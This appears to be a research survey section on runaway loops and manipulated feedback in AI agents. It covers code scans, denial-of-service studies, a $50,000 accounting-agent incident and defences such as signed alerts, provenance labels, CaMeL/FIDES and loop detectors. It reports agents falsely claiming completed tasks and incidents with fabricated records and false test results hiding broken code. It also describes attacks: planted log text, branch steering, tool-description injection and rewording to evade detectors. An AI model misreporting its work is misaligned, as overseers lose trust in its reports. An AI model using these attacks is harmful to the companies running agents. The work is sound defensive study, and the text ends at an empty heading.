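Some publicly available agents contain loops with no limit to stop them, and one company's agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 in an accidental loop. There is much less evidence that anyone has caused such a loop deliberately. Criminals have run up large AI bills, but in the documented cases they stole access to the models instead of manipulating an agent's feedback.

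### Searching code for endless loops

In July 2026, Hou and colleagues published a scan of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. They were looking for "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it.

Searching for ordinary programming loops would miss many of these failures, because developers who use an agent framework often don't write the loop themselves. They might define a tool in one file and a rule for choosing the next step in another, and the framework then runs the two in a cycle. IAL-Scan deals with this in three stages:

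1. It translates the project into a common format that records model calls, tool calls, limits and any data carried from one pass to the next. It has rules for eight frameworks, so it recognises the same behaviour under different names.
2. It links these elements into a graph and looks for feedback paths, where the result of a step can lead back to the same step.
3. For each path, it checks whether the repeated steps cost money or enlarge the stored data, what decides whether they continue, and whether a bound covers the whole path.

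A numeric limit in the code does not guarantee that a loop is bounded, because a limit on one agent has little effect if an outer loop keeps restarting it. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a bound either, because the model may never produce the output that triggers it.

Hou and colleagues illustrate this with Bisheng, an open-source project whose code includes a handler for web searches by models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The handler calls the model and checks why it stopped writing. If the model stopped to request a search, the handler adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. IAL-Scan traces this path from the model call to the longer conversation and back to the model call. The code contains a break command, but it ends only an inner loop that handles the tool requests. The outer loop continues until the model stops requesting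 searches, with no cap on calls or time. If a search result led the model to keep searching, nothing in this part of the code would stop it.

### What the scan found

IAL-Scan found 340 suspicious feedback paths in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that looked harmless, leaving 74 alerts. Two researchers reviewed each alert independently, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six alerts were for loops with limits that were hard to recognise from the code, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

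| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that send the agent back to an earlier step | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Unlimited retries often begin as a sensible way to handle errors. A project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan. If the plan is malformed, the software discards the error and asks again until it gets a plan it can read. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA does something similar when the model returns an empty reply. It adds a message asking for a real answer before each retry, so the conversation grows with every attempt.

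Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 failures could run up model costs, and that 19 could fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Calling those 19 "infinite" may be an exaggeration, since the provider would probably reject the request once the conversation grew too long, but the agent could have made many expensive calls by then.

The researchers confirmed the failures by reading the code. Their reading shows that the loop has no effective limit, but not that any of these agents has ever run out of control. The loop gain, the average number of further passes each pass triggers, might be well below 1 in normal use. The missing limit matters when an error or an attacker raises the gain.

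### Why 47 projects is not a prevalence estimate

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but it would be wrong to conclude that 0.7% of agents can loop forever.

IAL-Scan misses some failures. Hou and colleagues also had Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and GPT-5.5 on its own search the 264 projects with suspicious paths. They reviewed the extra alerts and confirmed seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They did not repeat this search in the other 6,285 projects, so the total number of missed failures is unknown. IAL-Scan's results also vary between runs. It found the same 340 paths in each of three runs, but the language model's filtering kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

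The sample is also limited to Python projects that use one of the eight frameworks and have at least one GitHub star, a kind of bookmark from a user. It leaves out companies' private code, which might be better or worse. A star is weak evidence that a project is used, and an abandoned project counts as much as one that thousands of people rely on.

Most importantly for this subject, the scan excludes agents that make no progress for reasons that do not appear in the code. If the triage agent had a limit of 50 steps and spent all of them asking a customer slightly different versions of the same question, IAL-Scan would not flag it. An agent could therefore pass the scan and still be vulnerable to an attack like LoopTrap.

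The count could also overstate the danger in some projects. A company might have a spending cap in its cloud account that does not appear in the project's code, or the conditions that start the loop might almost never occur.

### Flaws that exhaust memory and disk space

An outsider can also disable an agent by using up the resources of the computer it runs on. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents that run as web services and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen of the flaws, all in three projects (AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI), now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

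This study attacked working agents, unlike the scan for infinite loops. Its program, AgentDoS, finds the places where an agent stores data. A language model then writes ordinary requests that should reach those places, such as one to download and summarise a file. AgentDoS keeps revising the requests so that they use more memory or disk space, and reports a flaw if the agent stops responding.

The method of attack depends on when the agent releases stored data. If it clears its memory after every reply, the attacker must exhaust it with a single request. If it keeps data until the session ends, the attacker can spread the attack over several messages. Some agents never delete certain files, so the attacker can continue over as many sessions as necessary.

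One agent limited the number of turns in a session and the time for each download to 30 seconds, enough for a file of about 300 megabytes. But it kept the files after the session ended, so an attacker could open new sessions until the disk was full. Filling a 10-gigabyte disk would take at most 34 downloads. The developer made much the same mistake as the developers in Hou and colleagues' survey, setting a limit that did not cover the path the attacker could repeat.

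Real attacks might take longer than the tests did, because Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, but there may also be many more flaws than they found. They report that AgentDoS detected 36 of the 38 flaws in their benchmark (94.7%). The two it missed came from a random sample of 103 of the roughly 2,000 suspect places in the code that it had not flagged. If that sample was typical, AgentDoS missed about 39 flaws and found only about half. This estimate is very rough because it is based on two cases, but it suggests that 94.7% is too high.

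The two studies also reached different results on Bisheng. Hou and colleagues found an endless loop, while AgentDoS found no flaw. These results are compatible because AgentDoS tests for exhausted memory and disk space, not endless model calls. A company would need both kinds of test.

### The $50,000 accounting agent

An AI agent without a limit accidentally ran up a $50,000 cloud bill in a short time at a global financial-services company. Pogorelec (2026) covered the case for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The original source is *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant that draws on its investigations.

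*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the incident in more detail. A company it does not name used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent could both read and change internal billing databases. It encountered a corrupted null value (null is a database's marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem instead of stopping or passing the record to a person. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to other software and ran up about $50,000 in charges. This works out at more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. The agent also disrupted live transactions.

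Feeding malformed records to software is a standard way to test it and could well have revealed the loop, so Churchill goes too far in arguing that adversarial testing could not have caught the fault because nobody attacked the agent. The same weakness might also be open to attack, since a supplier who could get a similar value into the ledger through an invoice could start the loop on purpose.

### Agents that pass work back and forth

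In an escalation cycle, agents keep handing a case to each other because each relies on the other to resolve it, and every hand-off looks like progress. For example, a triage agent might send a ticket to a billing agent, which returns it with a request for more detail. The triage agent adds some and sends the ticket back.

The code survey suggests that agents could get stuck in this way. Conversations between agents with no turn limit appeared in 13 projects, more than any other pattern. Hou and colleagues also cite a developer's 2024 complaint that letting agents delegate work in CrewAI, one of the eight frameworks, led to an infinite loop. But they did not count handovers of responsibility separately from other conversations, so the survey can't show how common escalation cycles are.

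An unverified story, whose original source is unknown, circulates online. In RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, two agents called Analyzer and Verifier ask each other for clarification and changes for 11 days, at a cost of $47,000. However, the article also lists costs for four separate weeks, and these total only $25,658.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study of live agents in a controlled setting, provides better evidence for a much cheaper loop. Two agents told to relay messages to each other continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Radware's *A CTI Perspective on "Agents of Chaos" Research* describes a relay loop that lasted an hour, so accounts of the duration differ. Either way, the agents used few tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a malicious tool made Mistral Large write almost as many for a single request. An alarm based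 only on a loop's duration would have caught the relay but could easily have missed the accounting agent, which did its damage in under an hour.

### Malicious cases

The clearest cases of AI bills inflated by attackers involve stolen access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports bills of up to $1 million after attackers hijacked companies' accounts and resold the access. Fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies on several continents. The attackers ran up these charges directly, without needing to deceive the victims' own agents.

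In March 2026, Mandiant responded to numerous incidents linked to a group known as UNC6780 or TeamPCP, which used prompt injection, among other methods, to influence AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. A security scanner judges whether code is dangerous, so an attack on one is closer to the experiments with false reassurance than to those with endless loops.

None of these is a confirmed case of someone using false feedback to trap an agent in a loop, make it escalate the same case repeatedly or change its judgement of urgency. No such attack is widely known, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, partly because a victim could easily mistake the attack for an accident.

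### What accidental and deliberate loops leave in the logs

Stolen access is usually the easiest of these problems to identify, because an outsider is using the company's account for unrelated work. An accidental loop and an attack through feedback are much harder to tell apart, because in both the company's own agent repeats its usual actions with its own credentials.

The table shows what an investigator could expect to find, based on how each kind of incident works rather than on a comparison of real logs.

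| Evidence | Stolen access | Accidental loop | Manipulated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the calls | An outsider using the company's account | The company's agent | The company's agent |
| What the calls were for | Work unrelated to the company | The agent's normal task | The agent's normal task |
| What came before them | A stolen key or hijacked session | An error, bad data or an ordinary request | Material that an outsider supplied or influenced |
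| A useful test | Check where and how someone used the account | Repeat the task with the same error | Repeat the task without the suspect material |

Repeating the task can reveal what caused a loop, but not whether anyone intended it. A damaged file that a customer uploads by accident could start the same loop as a file prepared by an attacker. Stronger signs of intent would include the same unusual text in several places, or a series of new accounts that each send a slightly different version until one works.

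To look for these signs, a company has to keep the material the agent read and a record of where it came from. If the company logs only the time and cost of each call, it can tell that the agent looped but not why.

The last request before a failure can also mislead investigators. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who fills most of an agent's memory or disk space and then leaves. The next ordinary user pushes the agent over its limit, and the failure appears to be that user's fault. An investigator would need to examine how the space filled up over the previous hours or days.

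Billing records arrive too late to stop a fast loop like the accounting agent's. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service records a model call in its activity log within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. Alerts based on the activity log are faster, though that agent could still have made about a thousand calls in a few minutes.

### Why expensive failures dominate the record

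Someone usually questions a large bill, but a serious fault that the triage agent rates as minor costs the company nothing extra that day. Even if a customer complains later, the company may record the problem as a slow response and never connect it with the agent.

A large theft of AI credits can go unnoticed if nobody has to pay for them. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, nobody noticed for weeks.

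Incident collections include some hidden failures, but only those that someone eventually discovered. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, lists 30 incidents in which agents disrupted services or physical operations, some of them through runaway loops. It also lists 23 in which the damage was not immediately visible, including fabricated records and false test results that hid broken code. These counts are therefore not evidence that visible failures are more common.

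A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Let N₁ be the true number of runaway loops and N₂ the true number of misjudged cases, and let d₁ and d₂ be the shares of each that people discover and report. The ratio in the public record is then:

(N₁ / N₂) × (d₁ / d₂)

Suppose there are 100 loops and 100 misjudged cases, and people report 80% of the loops but only 10% of the misjudged cases. The record would contain 80 loops and 10 misjudged cases, so loops would seem eight times as common. Reliable estimates of these two rates, d₁ and d₂, would allow a correction, but they can't be estimated from an incident list because it leaves out the undiscovered cases.

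Companies will also miss errors if they rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted them. A company that recorded only the agents' reports, without checking the system as the researchers did, would have counted those tasks as successes.

A company can look for hidden errors by having people review a random sample of the cases that its agent closed or rated as minor. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, reviewers would need to check about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

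## Tests of checks on where feedback comes from and whether it is true

Checks on feedback can stop forged alerts, resent old messages, and many hidden instructions. They do much less against a real customer who lies, because the message is genuine and reading it is part of the agent's job.

A feedback integrity check can ask four questions:

- Source: did this come from the person or system it claims to come from?
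- Alteration and replay: has anyone changed it, or sent an old message again?
- Entitlement: may this source influence this particular decision?
- Corroboration: does independent evidence agree?

### How each check works

A digital signature shows which system sent an alert and whether anyone has changed it. The monitoring system computes a code from the alert and a secret key, then sends both the alert and the code. The agent's software checks the code with a matching key. The check fails if someone changed the alert or wrote it without the secret key.

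A signature alone does not prevent replay, because a copy of a genuine alert carries a genuine signature. The sender therefore adds the time and a single-use number before signing. The agent's software accepts the alert only if it meets three conditions:

1. The signature matches the alert, its time and its number.
2. The alert is no older than a set limit, such as five minutes.
3. The software has not accepted that number before.

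Because of the time limit, the software can delete each number after five minutes. The signature has to cover the time and the number, or an attacker could attach a new time and number to an old alert. It should also cover the ticket, so that nobody can intercept an engineer's note about one ticket and attach it to another.

Entitlement depends on provenance labels, which record where data came from. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes software that labels everything an agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from it. For data z derived from x and y, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rule as:

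ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ is the label and ⊔ selects the stricter of two labels, so a summary of one trusted note and one untrusted note is labeled untrusted. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as paging an engineer, the software checks the labels against the company's rules.

The triage agent probably needs more than two labels. A customer should be able to describe a fault but not set the ticket's priority. The monitoring system should be able to raise the priority but not close the ticket.

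For corroboration, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes comparing three kinds of monitoring data: metrics (counts and timings), traces (the path each request took) and logs. The software measures the disagreement d between them and treats them as consistent if:

d(metrics, traces, logs) ≤ δ

Engineers set the threshold δ on clean data before testing any attacks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests two simpler checks. One compares the number of events sent with the number that arrived. The other looks for a single source that supplies most of the evidence, such as one customer behind 90% of a tool's reported failures. Both papers present these checks as proposals.

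### Four kinds of misleading feedback on one ticket

The table applies the checks to the triage agent in the order above, stopping when one fails.

| Misleading feedback | Source | Alteration and replay | Entitlement | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged monitoring alert | Fails | | | |
| A real alert from last week, sent again | Passes | Fails | | |
| Three messages from one customer, each claiming serious trouble | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
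| A real alert that an outsider set off with faulty requests | Passes | Passes | Passes | Depends on the evidence |

The customer's three messages pass every check except corroboration. The customer has logged in, the messages are new and unaltered, and customers may report faults on their own tickets. The messages fail corroboration because all three come from one account and the monitoring system shows nothing unusual.

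In the earlier calculation, counting the three messages as one report reduced the estimated chance of urgency from 59% to 14%. Monitoring data can reduce it further. Suppose the monitoring system shows nothing unusual in 20% of urgent cases and 90% of non-urgent cases. If it shows nothing unusual this time, the odds of urgency are multiplied by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and the chance falls to about 3%.

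However, the same evidence would lower the estimate for three unrelated customers from 59% to 24%, just below the agent's 25% threshold for escalating. A monitor that misses one urgent case in five could therefore lead the agent to ignore a real outage.

The alert in the last row is harder to catch because metrics, traces and logs all record the same faulty requests and therefore agree. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. A test export would help more, since its success would show that customers can still export their invoices.

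Corroboration works only if some evidence is out of the attacker's reach. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot suppress every source of monitoring data and that at least one trustworthy source remains. A company would need to identify that source before an attack.

### Why a valid signature does not make a statement true

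A valid signature shows that the holder of the key sent a message and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the sender was honest or well informed.

Authentic records can also contain false statements. According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), users of a cloud service choose much of the text in its logs, including file names and details their software reports about itself. A provider that accurately records an attacker's text therefore passes it on to everyone who reads the log. Decoys, which defenders set up to attract intruders, can increase this risk by giving intruders more places to write.

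*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security-monitoring system that encrypts events and authenticates the computers that report them. The design still needs a filter for instructions hidden in those events and a separate check on the actions the model proposes.

### Removing outsiders' text from logs

The researchers who planted false explanations in error logs also built AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text before an incident-response agent reads the logs. It can do this because software writes most log entries in fixed formats, so defenders can identify in advance which parts an outsider can fill in.

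During set-up, AIOpsShield sends requests containing a unique marker to the application, then searches the monitoring data for that marker, because an attacker's text could appear wherever the marker does. A language model writes a template for each entry where the marker appears, and the researchers recommend that a person check the templates.

When the agent later asks for the logs, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that several errors involve one user. Engineers can still read the original logs.

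The attack succeeded in about 90% of 180 trials without the defence and never succeeded with it. General-purpose filters from Microsoft and Meta caught none of the planted text, and a third, DataSentinel, caught 15%.

AIOpsShield seemed to barely reduce the agent's success rate when there was no attacker. The researchers ran the agent three times on each of 12 simulated tasks, both with and without the defence. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The agent never solved five of the tasks either way, so a drop could have shown up only in the other seven.

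The researchers reran their original attacks and did not design new ones to defeat AIOpsShield. They argue that defenders have the advantage because they can inspect the application's source code and attackers usually can't. But an attacker who found a part of the log that AIOpsShield's set-up had missed could still get text through to the agent.

AIOpsShield also leaves the error count unchanged, so an attacker's faulty requests would still set off the alert and could make the incident look urgent. This approach would not suit support tickets either, because the triage agent must read a complaint to assess it, while an incident-response agent can usually do without users' text.

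A company also needs a way to check later what its agent read. Storing every log in full is expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the originals. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and recomputing it later would show whether anyone had changed the original.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

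CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planner reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an error code. Ordinary software runs the program, calls the tools and labels each value with its source and who may read it. An instruction hidden in a ticket can reach the quarantined model but not the planner.

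This design protects an agent against new instructions better than against false information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an attacker can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. For example, if the triage agent's program closes a ticket when the customer says the problem is fixed, a false "all fixed" would close it even though the planner never saw the message.

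*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, calls this "branch steering" and accepts it as a limit of the design. The attacker can influence which of the planner's branches runs but cannot add a new one. A company could therefore reduce the harm by making the program run a test export before it closes any ticket.

Labels can also fail to record an outsider's influence. Suppose a program gives every ticket normal priority and raises it if the customer mentions an outage. If the customer does not mention one, the priority stays normal because of what the customer wrote, but simple labelling software would still treat the priority as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified such a gap in CaMeL's software, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that the multi-agent version inherits it.

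Some tasks do not fit the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the planner cannot write a plan if the necessary steps can be learned only from the untrusted text. A triage agent often has this problem, because it has to read a ticket before it knows what to do.

FIDES, which researchers at Microsoft designed, is more flexible. It hides untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading their contents. The planner can also open a variable, but the software then treats the rest of the conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

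FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. But one false "yes" would be enough to close a ticket. The researchers did not test this option.

### What the protection costs

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. An agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions when undefended and none with FIDES and its rules in force.

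That zero depends partly on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting the runs. Across all the designs they tested, some of the cases they discounted were attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking secrets. But a false answer about whether a fault persists could be all an attacker wants from a triage agent.

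The table shows how many tasks the agents completed with no attack under way.

| Type of task | Share in which the next step depends on what the agent reads | Completed without a defence | Completed with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 53% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 48% |

The loss was greatest in banking and Slack, where agents most often had to choose their next step from material they had read. Triage agents do this constantly, so they might lose at least as much with FIDES. The travel result is partly due to GPT-4o's difficulty using hidden variables. The stronger model o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES.

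Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion from FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%, but argue that such comparisons are unfair because the undefended agents never wait for permission, whereas many real agents have to ask a person before doing anything consequential. If nobody is available to approve actions, an undefended agent using o3-mini completes only 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. This is a good argument for companies that already require approval, but if a company's triage agent acts alone, the defence would still reduce how much work the agent finishes.

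The team's design, PRUDENTIA, raised the figure to 59.1%. It builds on FIDES by telling the agent about the labels and rules, so that the agent can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. The agent can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving each job, but one mistaken endorsement could allow all ten.

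PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, in which agents comment on or upvote posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also completed at least as many tasks. However, the agent could do these tasks without reading what other users had written, so PRUDENTIA kept all of that text hidden. This would not be possible for most support tickets.

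The choice of rules also affects how many tasks the agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and an added filter on which tools the agent could use. With FIDES's rules, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks without an attack and 34.4% under attack. With the paper's own rules, which are based on where data came from, it completed 62.5% and 63.8%.

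### Attackers who know the defence

Knowing how FIDES or PRUDENTIA works gives an attacker little advantage if the company has labelled its data correctly and written suitable rules, because ordinary software enforces those rules. Defences that rely on a model's judgement are much weaker. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers defeated a combination of two such defences every time and 12 others about as easily.

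Even if the labels and rules are right, the guarantees of CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA depend on the tools themselves being trustworthy. They do not cover instructions hidden in a tool's description, which Zhou and colleagues used to prolong agents' work.

These designs also do little to stop an agent from working too long. PRUDENTIA and FIDES both let the agent take any action without outside consequences, such as reading another document. If it opens a planted page with instructions to do more research, it could keep reading without breaking any rule. AgentDojo and WASP measure hijacked actions, not wasted steps, so the results above do not show how often this would happen.

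Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs, the agent repeatedly attempted actions that broke the rules and made no progress. The experiment let those actions go ahead. If the software had blocked them, the agent might have given up sooner or tried more often.

Labels also need to persist between sessions, or a false memory could appear trustworthy in a later one. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for agents, keeps labels on files across commands and sessions. Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature.

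### Training agents on faulty tools

Another approach is to train the agent to recognise and recover from bad feedback. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 177,700 tool results from agents working on existing benchmarks and sorted the roughly 24,500 errors among them into eight kinds. The most common were unavailable servers, refused permissions and timeouts.

The team then built 557 simulated services and randomly replaced about one tool result in five with an error. They compared successful and failed runs on the same tasks to extract 1,170 recovery rules. They used these rules to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which no longer needed access to them after training.

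The main test used AgentNoiseBench, a separate benchmark with faulty or misleading tool results and confusing user messages. The model's score rose from 12.3% to 29.1% after training. The bad feedback misled the trained agent in 28.5% of runs, compared with 56.1% for the untrained model.

The training also improved performance without added noise, raising the average score on five benchmarks from 40.2% to 58.6%. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement on AgentNoiseBench came from resistance to bad feedback. On one group of tasks, the trained agent scored 62.1% normally and 38.4% with faulty tools, keeping about 62% of its normal score. The untrained model scored 26.2% and 14.1%, keeping about 54%. The comparison is rough because AgentNoiseBench scores agents more strictly, but it suggests that much of the gain came from general improvement.

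Among the tests with faulty tools, the trained agent's lead was largest when a result looked normal but was misleading. This is encouraging because such results are the closest to manipulated feedback. But it is unclear why the training helped with them, since all eight kinds of error in the training data were visible failures, such as an error code or a timeout.

The experiment also had no attacker. The errors in training were random, whereas an attacker could choose the most damaging lie and the best moment to tell it. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, scored 55.8% on AgentNoiseBench without this training, so a company might gain more by using a stronger model.

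### An independent check on progress

Xu and colleagues suggest having an independent module verify an agent's progress, but they did not test one. The module would decide when the agent stops, instead of leaving that decision to a model that has read the untrusted material.

The module would need its own evidence and a definition of "finished" that the company set before the agent began work. For the accounting ticket, it could run a test export and check the error count without reading the conversation.

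The closest test so far is of Liu's checker, which caught every planted fault. But that test used the faults to see whether agents would stop too early, whereas LoopTrap makes agents continue too long. How often a module rejects finished work therefore also matters. The language model in Liu's test withheld approval from 18 of 36 sound results.

Wrong rejections could create the loop the module is meant to prevent. If the agent tries again after each rejection, the chance that the module rejects finished work acts like the loop gain described earlier. When that chance is already high, a modest increase can add many attempts. An attacker who could raise it could therefore prolong the loop without influencing the agent.

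The module would also be hard to build for some tasks. Xu and colleagues note that external validation works only when software or a person can verify the result objectively. If they are right that open-ended tasks are more vulnerable to LoopTrap, the module would be easiest to build for the tasks that are least vulnerable.

A fair test would run LoopTrap on the same agents with and without the module, and let the attacker revise the text after each failure. It would need to count the extra steps and the tasks the module stopped too early.

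### When a second model adds little

Companies often ask a second model to review the first one's work. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Suppose each model accepts a false report with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both accept the report is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

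If p is 20%, both models accept the report 4% of the time when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. When ρ is 1, the second model adds no protection.

Models with similar weaknesses can make the same mistakes. Tayal and colleagues report that when models with shared biases debate an answer, they tend to agree without adding anything new, and that debate does not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods. A separately trained critic can do better, so it may help to choose a reviewer from a different family of models.

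But even very different models can make the same mistake if they read the same false evidence, such as a forged repair note. Similarly, Dong and colleagues argue that when a tool returns a wrong result in the right format, self-critique tends to repeat the error because nothing in the conversation contradicts the result.

The reviewer needs access to something the attacker did not write, such as the result of a test export.

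## Tests of loop detection and automatic circuit breakers

Automatic limits can stop a runaway agent even if nobody knows whether the feedback driving it is false. In tests, they greatly reduced the cost of some attacks, but they also ended legitimate tasks early. Detectors that check only for exact repetition can miss an attacker who changes the wording.

### Four ways to detect a loop

The simplest detector looks for identical calls. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Its software turns each tool call into a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tool's name and arguments, and keeps the last 20. If cᵢ is the fingerprint of call i, the detector fires after call t when some fingerprint f appears at least three times:

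#{ i : t − 19 ≤ i ≤ t and cᵢ = f } ≥ 3

An agent that keeps trying to read a missing file triggers this rule on its third attempt. The calls don't have to be consecutive, so the rule also catches an agent that alternates between two actions. It can't catch a repeating cycle of ten or more different calls, because by the time any call occurs a third time, its first occurrence has left the window.

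Other software counts only consecutive calls. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent gets a reminder after five identical calls, and the run ends after eight identical failures. Any change to the arguments restarts the count. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* has separate rules for an action that gives the same result four times, an action that fails three times, and two actions that alternate for six cycles.

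Sometimes repeating a call is reasonable, for example to check whether a repair has finished. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, therefore count a step as a loop only if both the call a and its result o match an earlier step:

(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some i < t

This avoids false alarms but gives an attacker a way to evade detection. In the attack by Yu and colleagues, a tool kept reporting new updates, so each result could differ from the last and never count as a repeat.

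A similarity detector catches calls or results that are nearly the same. Software converts two texts into lists of numbers, v and w, that represent their meaning, and compares them:

cos(v, w) = v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The detector fires when the similarity score exceeds a threshold. George, Ray and colleagues tested it in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) on 1,575 runs of an agent system that answers stock market questions. Unproductive cycles occurred in 57 runs. With a threshold of 0.85, the detector caught 52 of them but also raised 267 false alarms, mainly because price histories of different companies scored as similar.

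The team got better results by first looking for repeated sequences of steps and then checking only those runs for similar results. Based on the rates they report, this caught about 49 of the 57 cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. They chose the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Near-duplicate calls are a weak sign of trouble. Chen, Singh and colleagues found them in 76% of the tasks that an agent attempted with its full history, and the calls were more common in the tasks it solved. For example, an agent that searches for an invoice under several spellings makes near-duplicate calls while doing useful work.

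Another approach is to check whether the task has advanced. Let Sₜ be a record of the task's state after step t, such as the ticket's priority, the error count and the latest test result. The detector fires if nothing has changed for k steps:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ = … = Sₜ₋ₖ

*Diagnosing with Insights* combines this idea with similarity, defining a loop as a group of steps that has the same meaning as the previous group and makes no observable progress. The state must leave out anything an attacker can write. If it included the number of customer comments, for example, every false complaint would look like progress. Choosing k is also hard because an agent may need to read many documents before it changes anything.

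The last detector counts actions per case or source, whatever their content. If N(c, t) is the number of pages the agent has sent about case c in the hour before time t, the rule might be to block the next page when:

N(c, t) ≥ 3

A company could also count pages per customer or per affected service.

### Reworded complaints on one ticket

Suppose a customer sends the triage agent four false complaints about one ticket within an hour, each worded differently. The agent treats them as true and pages the engineer each time with a new summary.

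| Summary in the page | Identical calls so far | Pages about this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice exports failing | 1 | 1 |
| Finance team cannot export | 1 | 2 |
| Customer at risk of missing deadline | 1 | 3 |
| Export fault continues, payments at risk | 1 | Blocked |

The summary is one of the call's arguments, so each page has a different fingerprint and the exact detector never counts past one. The count per ticket does not depend on the summary, so it blocks the fourth page. A similarity detector might catch the rewording, depending on its threshold.

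Developers could instead leave the summary out of the fingerprint and keep only the tool's name and the ticket number. For agents that operate a computer by clicking, *CANDID* (2026) similarly treats clicks on nearby points as the same action. When that rule fires, the model checks the screen and its recent actions before the software intervenes.

An attacker could avoid the count per ticket by opening more tickets, and a count per customer by opening more accounts. A count per affected service would still rise, but it would also rise in a real outage that many customers reported.

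### What to do when a detector fires

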